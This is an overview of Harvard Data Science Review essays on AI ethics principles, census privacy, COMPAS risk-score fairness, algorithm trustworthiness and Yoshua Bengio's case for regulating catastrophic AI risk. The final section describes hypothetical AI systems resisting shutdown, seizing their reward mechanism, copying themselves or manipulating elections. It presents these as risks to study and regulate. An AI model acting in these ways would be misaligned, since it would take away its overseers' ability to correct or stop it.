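# Harvard Data Science Review essays on AI policy, regulation and societal risk

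## The journal and its early essays on principles and data governance

*Harvard Data Science Review* (HDSR) is a peer-reviewed, open-access journal about data science. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng founded it at Harvard and became its first editor-in-chief. The MIT Press publishes it for the Harvard Data Science Initiative, and it launched on 2 July 2019, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Harvard Data Science Review Launches* (2019). Its founders wanted a cross between a research journal, a teaching publication and a popular magazine, as MIT News reported in *MIT Press and Harvard Data Science Initiative launch the Harvard Data Science Review* (2019). The journal therefore publishes interviews, guest columns and letters as well as research articles. The editors invite commentaries on some articles, and the original authors may write a rejoinder. An HDSR piece on AI policy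 can be anything from an empirical study to a few pages of opinion.

Essays on AI and society appeared in the first issue, and a group of them followed in a May 2024 special issue, "Future Shock: Grappling With the Generative AI Revolution". Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Francine Berman, Ralf Herbrich and David Leslie edited the issue and discussed it with Meng in *Future Shock* (2024), an episode of the Harvard Data Science Review Podcast. Leslie and Meng wrote the editorial, also titled *Future Shock* (2024). The phrase "future shock" comes from a 1970 book by Alvin Toffler, and Queen Mary University of London described it as a society's struggle to adapt to very fast change. An advance notice from UMass Amherst listed some of the editors' questions, including whether the pace of generative AI was putting unsustainable pressure on the norms of research, teaching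 and academic publishing.

The special issue includes the Policy Forum, a set of short position papers written like newspaper op-eds. Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute in London, co-edited it. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Future Shock*, the contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Rachel Coldicutt of the British consultancy Careful Industries, Jacob Metcalf, and Shmyla Khan, formerly of the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan. The university hosted the launch on 20 June 2024. Nicola Solomon, who chairs the Creators' Rights Alliance, told the audience that companies had taken creative work without proper payment and called for licences. The panel as a whole pressed for international cooperation, investment in safety research and regulation in the public interest.

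The essays discussed below are a selection from the journal's much larger output. They range from the first issue in 2019 to the 2024 special issue.

### Floridi and Cowls's five principles

By 2019 companies, governments and professional bodies had issued so many statements of AI ethics that the number itself was a problem. Most were redundant if they agreed, and a developer or legislator had no obvious way to choose between them if they didn't. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and Josh Cowls addressed this "principle proliferation" in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), published in HDSR's first issue. They wrote that the worst outcome would be a "market for principles" where organisations shop for the list that suits them. Their worry is close to what later critics of the industry call ethics washing.

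They set three conditions for including a document. It had to be no more than three years old. It had to deal with AI's effect on society as a whole, which ruled out codes for a single industry or sector. And it had to come from a reputable body that brought together several kinds of stakeholder and had at least national scope. They compared six documents, and the last column below gives their own count of how many of their five final principles each one contains.

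| Document | Body behind it | Date | Of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, with conference attendees | January 2017 | 5 |
| Montreal Declaration | University of Montreal | November 2017 | 5 |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2 | IEEE, the engineers' association | December 2017 | 3 |
| Statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems | European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission | March 2018 | 5 |
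| *AI in the UK* | House of Lords AI committee | April 2018 | 5 |
| Tenets | Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations | 2018 | 4 |

Together the six documents yielded 47 principles. Floridi and Cowls dropped five principles about the conduct of AI research from Asilomar's 23 and kept three of the Partnership's eight tenets. Asilomar still supplies 18 of the 47, while the House of Lords supplies five, so the total depends a good deal on how finely each group divided its commitments.

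Floridi and Cowls then sorted the principles under four headings. They took these from the standard set of principles in medical ethics, set out in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's power to decide for themselves) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). They considered bioethics the applied field most similar to digital ethics because both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments.

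Floridi and Cowls sorted the House of Lords committee's AI code by principle. They filed its call for AI to "be developed for the common good and the benefit of humanity" under beneficence, and its demand for "intelligibility" under explicability, the principle they were about to add. The committee also held that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Floridi and Cowls put this under autonomy, as a narrow version of the idea that people should limit what they hand over to machines, but it fits at least as naturally under non-maleficence. They support their sorting with quotations and a table of ticks but report no scoring rule or second reader, so other researchers might well have sorted the code differently.

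Of the four principles borrowed from medicine, autonomy changed most. Floridi and Cowls turned it into a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves and which to leave to a machine, and can take any decision back. Their example is a pilot who can switch off the automatic pilot and fly the plane.

Floridi and Cowls called their fifth principle explicability. It grew out of a question that rarely arises in medicine, that of who is the doctor and who is the patient. A small fraction of humanity builds AI and nearly everyone else lives with the results, so "we" may be in either role. In all six documents, Floridi and Cowls found some demand that people be able to understand AI's decisions and hold someone to account for them, though the terms varied. Two documents used "transparency", a third used "transparency" and "accountability",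 and the Lords' report used "intelligibility". Explicability combines intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?" for lay people as well as engineers, with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

They argue that the other four principles depend on this one. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm without some understanding of what it is doing, and they cannot sensibly delegate a decision to it without knowing how it would act in their place. A victim of injustice needs to know whom to hold responsible, which requires knowing why the bad outcome came about. The principle is broader than the demand for open formulas in the later HDSR dispute over risk scores, since a company could publish a formula without making clear who is responsible for the result.

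Floridi and Cowls call the overlap among the six documents "impressive and reassuring", but they concede that the drafters often used similar terms to mean different things. Under beneficence, the Montreal drafters had in mind the well-being of "all sentient creatures" and the IEEE's drafters that of human beings, aims that can conflict when the interests of people and animals differ. Under non-maleficence, Floridi and Cowls found it unclear whether the duty to avoid harm fell on the developers or on the technology. They also acknowledge that the sample was limited, since every document came from either a global initiative or a western liberal democracy, and they wanted other regions represented, China in particular.

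Even if everyone agreed on the five principles and what they mean, the framework would neither rank them nor bind anyone to follow them. Without a ranking, it cannot settle cases in which two principles conflict. For example, a hospital might have to choose between a very accurate diagnostic system that no one can explain and a less accurate one that doctors can follow. Beneficence favours the first and explicability the second, and the framework has no rule for weighing them. Because the framework is not binding, a company can also endorse all five principles without changing what it does.

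Floridi and Cowls offer their framework as an "architecture" within which others write laws, technical standards and best practices for particular sectors and countries, leaving enforcement to the law. *AI4People* (2018), which they wrote with eleven others, had already used the same six documents and five principles to support 20 policy recommendations for Europe. It described legal compliance as the least one can ask of an organisation and ethics as what the organisation should do beyond that, much as playing a game well takes more than following its rules.

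This is a fair reply to the complaint about enforcement, because a set of headings isn't expected to impose penalties. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about conflicts between principles, because it leaves whoever drafts the rules for hospitals or courts to weigh one principle against another. The framework gives those drafters a shared vocabulary but no method for weighing the principles.

Floridi and Cowls report that the European Commission's expert group on AI largely adopted the framework in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and that those guidelines influenced an OECD recommendation that reached 42 countries. This uptake is weaker evidence that the principles are right than it looks, because Floridi, as the article discloses, chaired the AI4People project and sat on the Commission's expert group. The later documents therefore do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

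### Data governance

Much of the weighing that Floridi and Cowls left to others happens well before anyone builds a model, when people decide what to record, who may see it and in what form. Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and interpret data. In the same first issue of HDSR, Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science at the University of Exeter, argued that data governance also determines what data mean.

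Leonelli (2019), in *Data Governance is Key to Interpretation*, started from a change in how scientists regard data. Since the first scientific journals in the seventeenth century, researchers had treated data as the private property of whoever produced them, useful as evidence for one hypothesis and intelligible mainly to people who knew how the measurements were made. In recent decades data have become public goods and commodities in their own right. Researchers now often begin an inquiry by consulting a database that strangers built, and they expect data to become more valuable with wider circulation.

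After fifteen years of studying how scientists handle data, Leonelli concluded that data can travel without carrying their meaning with them. One researcher can use a set of forest photographs to study how a species of tree grows, another to spot the symptoms of an infection, a third to look for parasites, and a fourth to see how weather affects photosynthesis. The resolution and colours of the pictures limit what anyone can do with them, as do the choices of whoever handles them, who may zoom in on a leaf, add labels or convert the files to match another botanical collection. Her other example is "Photograph 51", the X-ray image that Rosalind Franklin and James Watson interpreted differently.

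Leonelli calls this a "relational" view of data. An object counts as data when somebody treats it as possible evidence for a claim, in a way that others can in principle scrutinise, and it can stop being data when circumstances change. She still holds that some datasets are better than others, because the reliability of data depends on the credibility and strictness of the processes used to produce and analyse them. But people have to judge quality in relation to a particular purpose, and she doubts that there can be one universal test of it, since a standard that works in one field may not transfer to another, or even to a different use of the same data.

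Leonelli defines data governance in practical terms, as the strategies and tools people use to identify, manage and disseminate data. If these shape what researchers can conclude, database managers, librarians and laboratory technicians are doing part of the science, and funders should pay for their work and insist that they document it. Ethical concerns about sharing data also become hard to separate from scientific concerns about data quality. But her cases come almost entirely from research, where people who interpret the same data differently can usually keep working together, whereas in government everybody may have to rely on the same figures.

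Every ten years the US census counts the population, and the results decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and help decide where federal money goes. Federal law also forbids the Census Bureau from publishing figures that would identify anyone. These two duties conflicted in the 2020 count, and in *Differential Perspectives*, danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy (2022) studied the resulting dispute. They drew on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews, and showed drafts to 54 people on different sides. Both had ties to the bureau, which gave boyd access to observe its work and partly funded Sarathy. Sarathy had also contributed to a software project for the privacy method at issue.

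The trouble began in 2003, when the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that someone with enough published statistics about a database can reconstruct the individual records in it. The bureau publishes billions of statistics. Three years later four cryptographers proposed a remedy, differential privacy, which is a standard for how much a publication may reveal about any one person. In its usual form, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the "privacy-loss budget". At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the output reveals almost nothing about an individual; at ε = 3 it is about 20. The smaller the budget, the more random noise a statistical agency has to add to its figures.

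Since 1990, the Census Bureau had added noise to census data by "swapping" households that stood out with households in nearby areas. It kept the details secret because disclosing them would have weakened the protection, so users could not measure the error. In 2018, the bureau announced that it would move to differential privacy and asked users which statistics they needed most. Its scientists expected people to welcome the openness, but many users had not known that the bureau altered the data at all, and they replied that they needed all of it.

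According to boyd and Sarathy, two "statistical illusions" broke down at this point. The first was that the published figures were the truth. To let people test the new system, the bureau ran its confidential 2010 records through it and released the output. Outsiders could not see the confidential records, so they compared this output with the figures the bureau had published after the 2010 census, which swapping had already altered. Any gap they found included errors from both methods. Political scientists and statisticians at Harvard and elsewhere nevertheless relied on such a comparison to report that the new system would change how states draw electoral districts.

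In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) defended themselves by arguing that a policy evaluation can be meaningful without a perfect ground truth. They have a point, since the people who draw districts work from whatever the Census Bureau publishes, and switching from one published version to another can move a boundary regardless of which version is closer to the truth. But comparing two altered datasets cannot by itself show which is more accurate, and much of the public argument was about accuracy.

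The second illusion concerned format. The bureau decided early on that the new system must produce records of whole individuals, partly because its other software required them and partly because fractional or negative counts of people would have upset lawyers and judges. This requirement distorted the counts. If a block has two residents, random noise might turn the 2 into a 5 or a −1. The 5 can stand, but the −1 has to be raised to at least zero, so counts for thinly populated places come out too high on average. Most complaints about data quality traced back to this clean-up step, not to differential privacy itself. To limit the damage, the bureau chose a larger ε than most people expected, and critics then quoted the inventors of differential privacy against the bureau. Privacy experts asked for the noisy figures from before the clean-up so that they could check the system. The bureau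 had not released them when boyd and Sarathy wrote, and the experts, who might have been its best defenders, declined to endorse the result in full.

Boyd and Sarathy argue that a shared picture of the census as a neutral headcount, which they call a "statistical imaginary", had broken down. People had trusted the numbers because they trusted the bureau, and the bureau now defended its new method by pointing to errors in numbers it had long asked them to trust. Further blog posts, webinars and test files made the hostility worse. Alabama sued, and the district court sided with the government on procedural grounds without addressing the technical questions. Boyd and Sarathy conclude that better communication will not repair the breakdown, and that users and officials have to accept that data always have limits and that someone must govern them.

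The episode bears directly on explicability because the bureau lost trust by publishing its code, which is a literal answer to the question of how the system works. According to boyd and Sarathy, transparency helps only among people who already share an understanding of how data are produced. *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) later returned to the same case for lessons about government use of algorithms, where reformers often propose transparency and public participation as ways to keep trust. But the bureau was only partly open. It released code that few users could read and withheld the intermediate figures experts had asked for, so the census is better evidence against disclosing the wrong things than against disclosure itself.

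## Secret risk scores, fairness and trust in algorithms

HDSR carried a long exchange about the consequences of secrecy in COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. US officials use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), kept the method secret, unlike the Census Bureau, which lost trust after opening up its method.

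In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS score. Loomis argued that he could not test the validity of a secret formula, that the score described people like him rather than him as an individual, and that it improperly took gender into account. The court rejected the challenge, partly because Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that he could not see how much each answer counted, and that the court never addressed this.

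### Why definitions of fairness conflict

In May of the same year the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants whom the police did not rearrest, COMPAS had wrongly marked 45% of Black people and 24% of white people as future reoffenders, according to *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017). These percentages are called false positive rates. Northpointe answered that a given score, such as 4 out of 10, corresponded to the same risk of rearrest whatever a person's race, according to *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019). Both claims could be true of the same data.

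Suppose a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 100, and more people reoffend in the first group than in the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

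The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flag means the same thing in both. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a flag as a similar person in group B. If *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

false positive rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

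When *c* and *v* are equal across groups, only *p* can differ, so the group with more reoffending must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose the designers insist on a false positive rate of 17% in both groups and still want to catch 30 reoffenders in group A. They can then wrongly flag only about nine people there, so 30 of the 39 people flagged (77%) will reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, and a flag will no longer mean the same thing in both groups. For any tool that catches any reoffenders, all three measures can match only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the tool never flags the wrong person.

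To equalise the error rates in Broward County, Northpointe would have had to give some Black defendants lower scores than white defendants with similar records, or set a higher cut-off for Black defendants. Some people would call that unfair too. The data are also a problem, because COMPAS researchers measure reoffending by rearrest. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* suggests that neither side's definition of fairness is suitable if the police are more likely to rearrest Black people who reoffend than white people who do.

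### Reconstructing COMPAS

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that this debate had stalled and that courts should insist on transparency first, meaning that anyone can inspect the formula and inputs behind a score. They worked out part of the formula from outside to try to show the harm secrecy does.

The analysis used the Broward County data that ProPublica had published, along with probation records from the county clerk. These were enough to compute most of the inputs on criminal history, but they didn't include answers to the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violent-crime score as a weighted sum but does not give the weights. The score is lower for people who are older or were older at their first arrest, and higher for people with a history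 of violence, a history of noncompliance, or problems with work or education.

Rudin and her co-authors looked for people whose other inputs were all as low as possible, such as someone with no criminal history whose first arrest had just happened. Age alone should determine such a person's score. On a plot of everyone's score against age, these people should lie along the bottom edge, and if the guide's equation is right that edge should be a straight line. It bends. The general score falls by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violent-crime score drops about eight times as fast before 22 as it does after 48. (These are points on the raw scale, before Northpointe converts them to a score from 1 to 10.)

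Each curve is based on only about 100 people. The curves also depend on the assumption that, at nearly every age, someone had the lowest possible answers to questions the researchers couldn't see. Nobody outside the company can confirm this assumption.

Next they subtracted the age curve and tried to explain what was left. Criminal history and race each explained surprisingly little of it. Adding race to their best model of the general score cut its typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. The missing answers about work and drugs are a worry because they probably differ by race. If they do, race should have served as a stand-in for them and improved the predictions, but it barely did. This indirect test is sensible, though weaker than seeing the answers.

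ProPublica had reached the opposite conclusion using a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Its reporters sorted defendants into three broad age bands, which treated risk as constant within each band. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, so an effect of age could easily appear in the model as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues make a good case that this regression does not establish racial bias. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp had also faulted ProPublica's statistics in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016).

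Their case against ProPublica's other finding, the gap in false positive rates, is weaker. They tested a rule that flags only people aged 24 or under, and it too had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, by about 10%. The abstract calls this rule just as "unfair" as COMPAS, but the article reports a larger gap for COMPAS. They add that a rule using age and the number of prior offences does match it. The comparison shows that unequal error rates can arise without any use of race, but someone who objects to the burden on Black defendants who would not have reoffended may object to the age rule for the same reason. Rudin and her co-authors accept this, but argue that people can sensibly debate whether an age rule is fair because they can see what it does.

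### Errors nobody can check

Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. A parole board denied release to Glenn Rodríguez after someone entered a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only after the decision. He could show that the answer was wrong, but not that it had changed his score, because he didn't have the formula. His case is the best evidence that checking the answers isn't enough, contrary to what Loomis had been told.

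Rudin and her co-authors suspect that such mistakes are common. They list people with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who got a 1 for violence, but they can't tell whether these are errors. They also warn that with more than 100 questions, a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form. This overstates the problem, because 137 questions would produce an average of 1.4 errors per form, and about a quarter of forms would have none. The company, equivant, had also objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that most of the 137 items identify a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The violent-crime score uses at most 26 of them, and at the same error rate about three-quarters of forms would have no mistakes in those items.

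An open formula also doesn't prevent typing errors. In a California case that the article cites, someone understated a man's criminal history in a simple, transparent scoring system. Officials then released him before trial, and he killed a bystander. Transparency helps people catch such mistakes only if someone checks for them.

The paper proposes replacing COMPAS with simpler models. It cites several studies, including some by the same researchers, in which short rules based on age and past offences predicted reoffending as well as complicated models did. If that is right, the usual argument for trade secrets, that companies won't invest without them, is weak here, because academics already build equally good tools for free.

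### The commentaries and the rejoinder

HDSR published six invited commentaries. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the developer. They said that the guide's equation was an informal description for practitioners, who did not need to know how the company transformed the variables. They added that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its inputs and logic. They also found a flaw in the reconstruction. The researchers had counted charges, but COMPAS counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges.

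Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answered the first point: "It is an equation!" Their argument is the stronger one, because by calling the equation informal, the company all but conceded that age enters the score in a way the guide does not describe. On access, they noted that "agency" does not include the defendant, who in Wisconsin gets only a notice that the calculation is proprietary. They reran their analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer link to criminal history, so their earlier finding that criminal history hardly matters deserves less confidence than their finding about age. The company also described the model as logistic regression, a standard method, and said it was trying to make the model public under a patent. Rudin and colleagues welcomed this as a big change and asked why anyone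 had gone to court to protect such an ordinary model.

Brandon Garrett, writing as a lawyer in *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, argued that many risk tools are neither secret nor complicated, so findings about one product in one county may not apply to others. But he was also concerned about secrecy in facial recognition and the software that analyses mixed DNA samples, and wanted legislation to regulate them. The Loomis court was reassured that the risk score was only advisory and that judges could discount it, but Garrett pointed out that the judge understands the score no better than the defence does. The rejoinder adds that a judge who wants to allow for something outside the database, such as a new drug treatment programme, can't sensibly adjust a score without knowing what has already gone into it.

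Alexandra Chouldechova raised the most serious objection, in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*. She agreed that transparency matters but wrote that "algorithms do not do very much". They inform decisions that people make, and no equation exists for the whole decision, so publishing the formula lets people inspect only part of the process. According to the rejoinder, she also argued that simplicity may have to give way to other kinds of fairness, and that a simple model may hide the effects of unrepresentative data just as effectively as a complex one. She cited studies of a health-care algorithm and of face-analysis software in which basic outcome statistics were enough to expose unfair treatment.

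Rudin and her co-authors replied that for most datasets many models are about equally accurate, so designers should look for one that is also simple and fair before they give up either. They doubted that ProPublica would have written its article if everyone had known COMPAS to be a simple function of age and criminal history. They may be right, but this is a guess about journalists. They mostly didn't address Chouldechova's examples, and instead discussed other benefits of an open formula, such as catching typing errors. Those benefits are real, but Chouldechova's examples still show that outsiders can find unfairness without the formula if they can get data on outcomes, as ProPublica did.

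### Whether fairness is the right question

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) takes Chouldechova's objection further, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes that work as a long exercise in disillusionment.

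Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, he suggests, it would still be an open question whether the state may lock people up for crimes they might commit. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can pick out people dangerous enough to justify detention. Equalizing error rates or publishing the formula would not resolve that objection.

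People also respond to risk scores in ways that an audit of the algorithm alone would miss. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Research that Narayanan quotes traced this difference to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

Narayanan thinks the attention to bias in hiring tools has let vendors avoid the more basic question of whether their products predict job performance. A tool could treat every group equally and still fail to do that. Audits for bias are now standard, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test how well its product predicts performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

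Narayanan's alternative is to study the whole organisation that makes the decision, including its goals, staff and appeals process. His argument also bears on Floridi and Cowls's decision not to rank their principles. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank values in the abstract and discover their priorities only by choosing between particular policies. If Lindblom was right, no framework could have supplied the ranking. But software needs its goals stated in advance, so somebody has to set the priorities, and too often engineers do it.

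"Category error" still seems too strong. Narayanan's own textbook treats unequal error rates as a warning sign that a wider system may be discriminatory, and ProPublica's figures served as that kind of warning. He acknowledges that campaigners for fairness have won some changes. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased CV screener, and British police altered a risk tool called HART over concern that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. He also admits that it is hard to test whether such small repairs delay larger reforms.

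### Spiegelhalter on trustworthy claims

In *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020), the statistician David Spiegelhalter started by asking whether we should believe what we hear. He distinguished claims made *about* an algorithm from claims made *by* it. Northpointe's equation was a claim about COMPAS, while the score on Rodríguez's form was a claim by COMPAS about him. The two kinds of claim need different evidence because a tool that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular person.

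Spiegelhalter had presented many of the same ideas two years earlier in a talk, *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018). He followed the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who says that organisations should try to demonstrate that they are trustworthy and not simply try to increase trust. Disclosing information is not enough, because it also has to be accessible, intelligible, usable and open to assessment. In the HDSR essay he calls this goal "intelligent transparency". His example is Predict, a website that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery. It offers five levels of explanation, from a verbal gist through interactive charts, tables and mathematics to the code. The Census Bureau, by contrast, had offered code to people who mostly needed one of the earlier levels. A public rule can still baffle the people it affects, as The Irish Times' *Beware the rise of the black box algorithm* (2022)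 illustrates with an algorithm for choosing whom to make redundant.

To test the claims themselves, he proposed four phases modelled on drug trials.

| Phase | Drugs | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety tests on people | Performance on test cases |
| 2 | Early estimates of benefit in selected patients | Comparison with human experts, and tests with users |
| 3 | Randomised trials against existing treatment | Controlled trials of the effect in actual use |
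| 4 | Monitoring for long-term side effects | Monitoring for problems in routine use |

The work on COMPAS described above belongs almost entirely to the first phase, since it measures how well scores match later arrests. An older hospital trial from the talk shows why such measurements can mislead. Researchers randomly assigned 40 junior doctors to work with or without forms and a computer program for diagnosing abdominal pain, and followed more than 5,000 patients. The program was clumsy and only 64% accurate, and it very rarely corrected a doctor's mistaken first diagnosis. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, admissions and surgery fell by more than 45%, which nobody could have predicted from the program's accuracy, let alone its formula. Spiegelhalter attributes the drop to the forms and the computer pushing junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis.

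A much larger example of the third phase is a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped radiologists detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

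The main measure was interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 without (roughly 93). The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and it did. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented it as a reduction that AI had achieved. In Spiegelhalter's terms, that was an unsound claim about the algorithm, even though the trial itself was sound.

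The trial gives hospitals good reason to rely on the software whether or not anyone can understand how it reaches its results, which counts against the view that transparency must always come first. Courts could run similar trials by randomly choosing which judges see a risk score and then comparing rates of detention and crime. The results would show whether the scores help overall, but they would not have helped Rodríguez, who needed to know how one wrong answer had affected his own score.

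## Yoshua Bengio's case for government action against catastrophic risk

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, for work on neural networks. He thinks future AI systems could do harm that nobody would then be able to fix, whereas Spiegelhalter's four phases depend on people being able to use an algorithm, watch what happens and fix it if it does harm. In *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, his essay for HDSR's special issue, Bengio (2024) argued that governments should act early against catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm from AI. Such harm could come from misuse or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that pursues its own goals.

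The essay is a revised transcript of Bengio's July 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The details of the argument given here come from his written submission, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

### From capable systems to catastrophe

Bengio had once expected human-level AI, meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks, to take between a few decades and a century. After ChatGPT, he shortened his estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades. He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, now gave the same range. Hinton believed researchers probably had all the ingredients already, while Bengio and LeCun thought AI still lacked parts of reasoning. Bengio also saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, since computers can learn from many sources at once and copy what they learn to other machines.

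The short end of the range worried Bengio most, because he expected regulators and international organisations to need well over five years to prepare. His argument is therefore fairly robust to mistakes about dates. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, even someone who expects human-level AI in fifteen years has little time to spare.

Bengio then separates a system's goals from its ability to achieve them. Engineers can improve the ability without improving the goals, and a malicious user can direct the same ability at a different goal by changing the instructions. Well-meaning users can also struggle to specify what they want, a problem Bengio compares to writing a contract. One company cannot list every circumstance that might arise, so the other can follow the letter of the contract and still defeat its purpose. Researchers have not solved the alignment problem, which is the difficulty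 of getting an AI system to do what its designers meant.

The testimony describes several ways AI could cause major harm. Someone might deliberately use it as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or run a disinformation campaign. It might also do damage that nobody intended, as when a biased algorithm decides on loans or officers in a nuclear crisis trust a computer's faulty recommendation. Finally, people could lose control of an AI system, either because someone deliberately gives it the goal of preserving itself or, without anyone intending it, because the system resists being switched off so that it can finish its task.

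This last case depends mainly on two premises, that AI systems may pursue self-preservation and that no known method rules this out. Bengio explained the first in more detail in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a blog post from about a year after the testimony. Suppose developers give a system a goal G and a safety specification S, which they can only write approximately. There is no problem if G is easy to achieve under every reading of S, but if it is hard, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both and is likely to find a reading of S that nobody intended, much as a company's lawyers find loopholes. Staying switched on helps with almost any G. A system that learns by maximising a reward might also seize control of the reward mechanism, and it would then have a reason to stop people from taking it back.

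Bengio returned to the second premise in a later statement to the Senate, calling loss of control "a risk we have yet to learn how to mitigate". Queen Mary University of London reported that he repeated the point at the special issue's launch in June 2024, where Rachel Coldicutt objected to the media's focus on existential risks.

The second premise is firmer, since nobody has produced a method that guarantees control. The first shows that self-preservation is possible, but not how likely it is or how far a system would go to protect itself. Bengio partly avoids this problem by shifting the burden of proof. He asks senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account, and then asks whether it would be impossible for the AI to copy itself, earn money or manipulate an election. Few people could answer yes, but being unable to prove something impossible is a weak reason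 for any particular law.

His better argument is that the probability is not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of human extinction. Bengio accepts that such figures are intuitions and cannot settle policy on their own. But people insure against much smaller risks, and he is right that his argument is very different from Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any probability, however small.

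### What Bengio asked governments to do

Bengio's testimony names four factors that determine how much harm an AI system can do, and he treats each as a point where governments can intervene.

| Factor | What it covers | Examples of his proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can build, use or modify powerful systems | Licences for companies and people; limits on sharing the most capable models |
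| Misalignment | How far a system's behaviour departs from what people intended | Independent audits; bans on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
| Raw intellectual power | Algorithms, computing power and data | A register of systems that use more than a set amount of computing power in training |
| Scope of actions | What a system can affect, and how well society can resist | Limits on internet access and tools; in-person identity checks for social media accounts |

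Bengio wanted national regulation to set mandatory standards, with criminal penalties for building systems that have dangerous capabilities. He said scrutiny should be stricter than for medicines or nuclear power. Because AI changes quickly, he suggested that legislation set broad objectives and let regulators fill in and revise the details.

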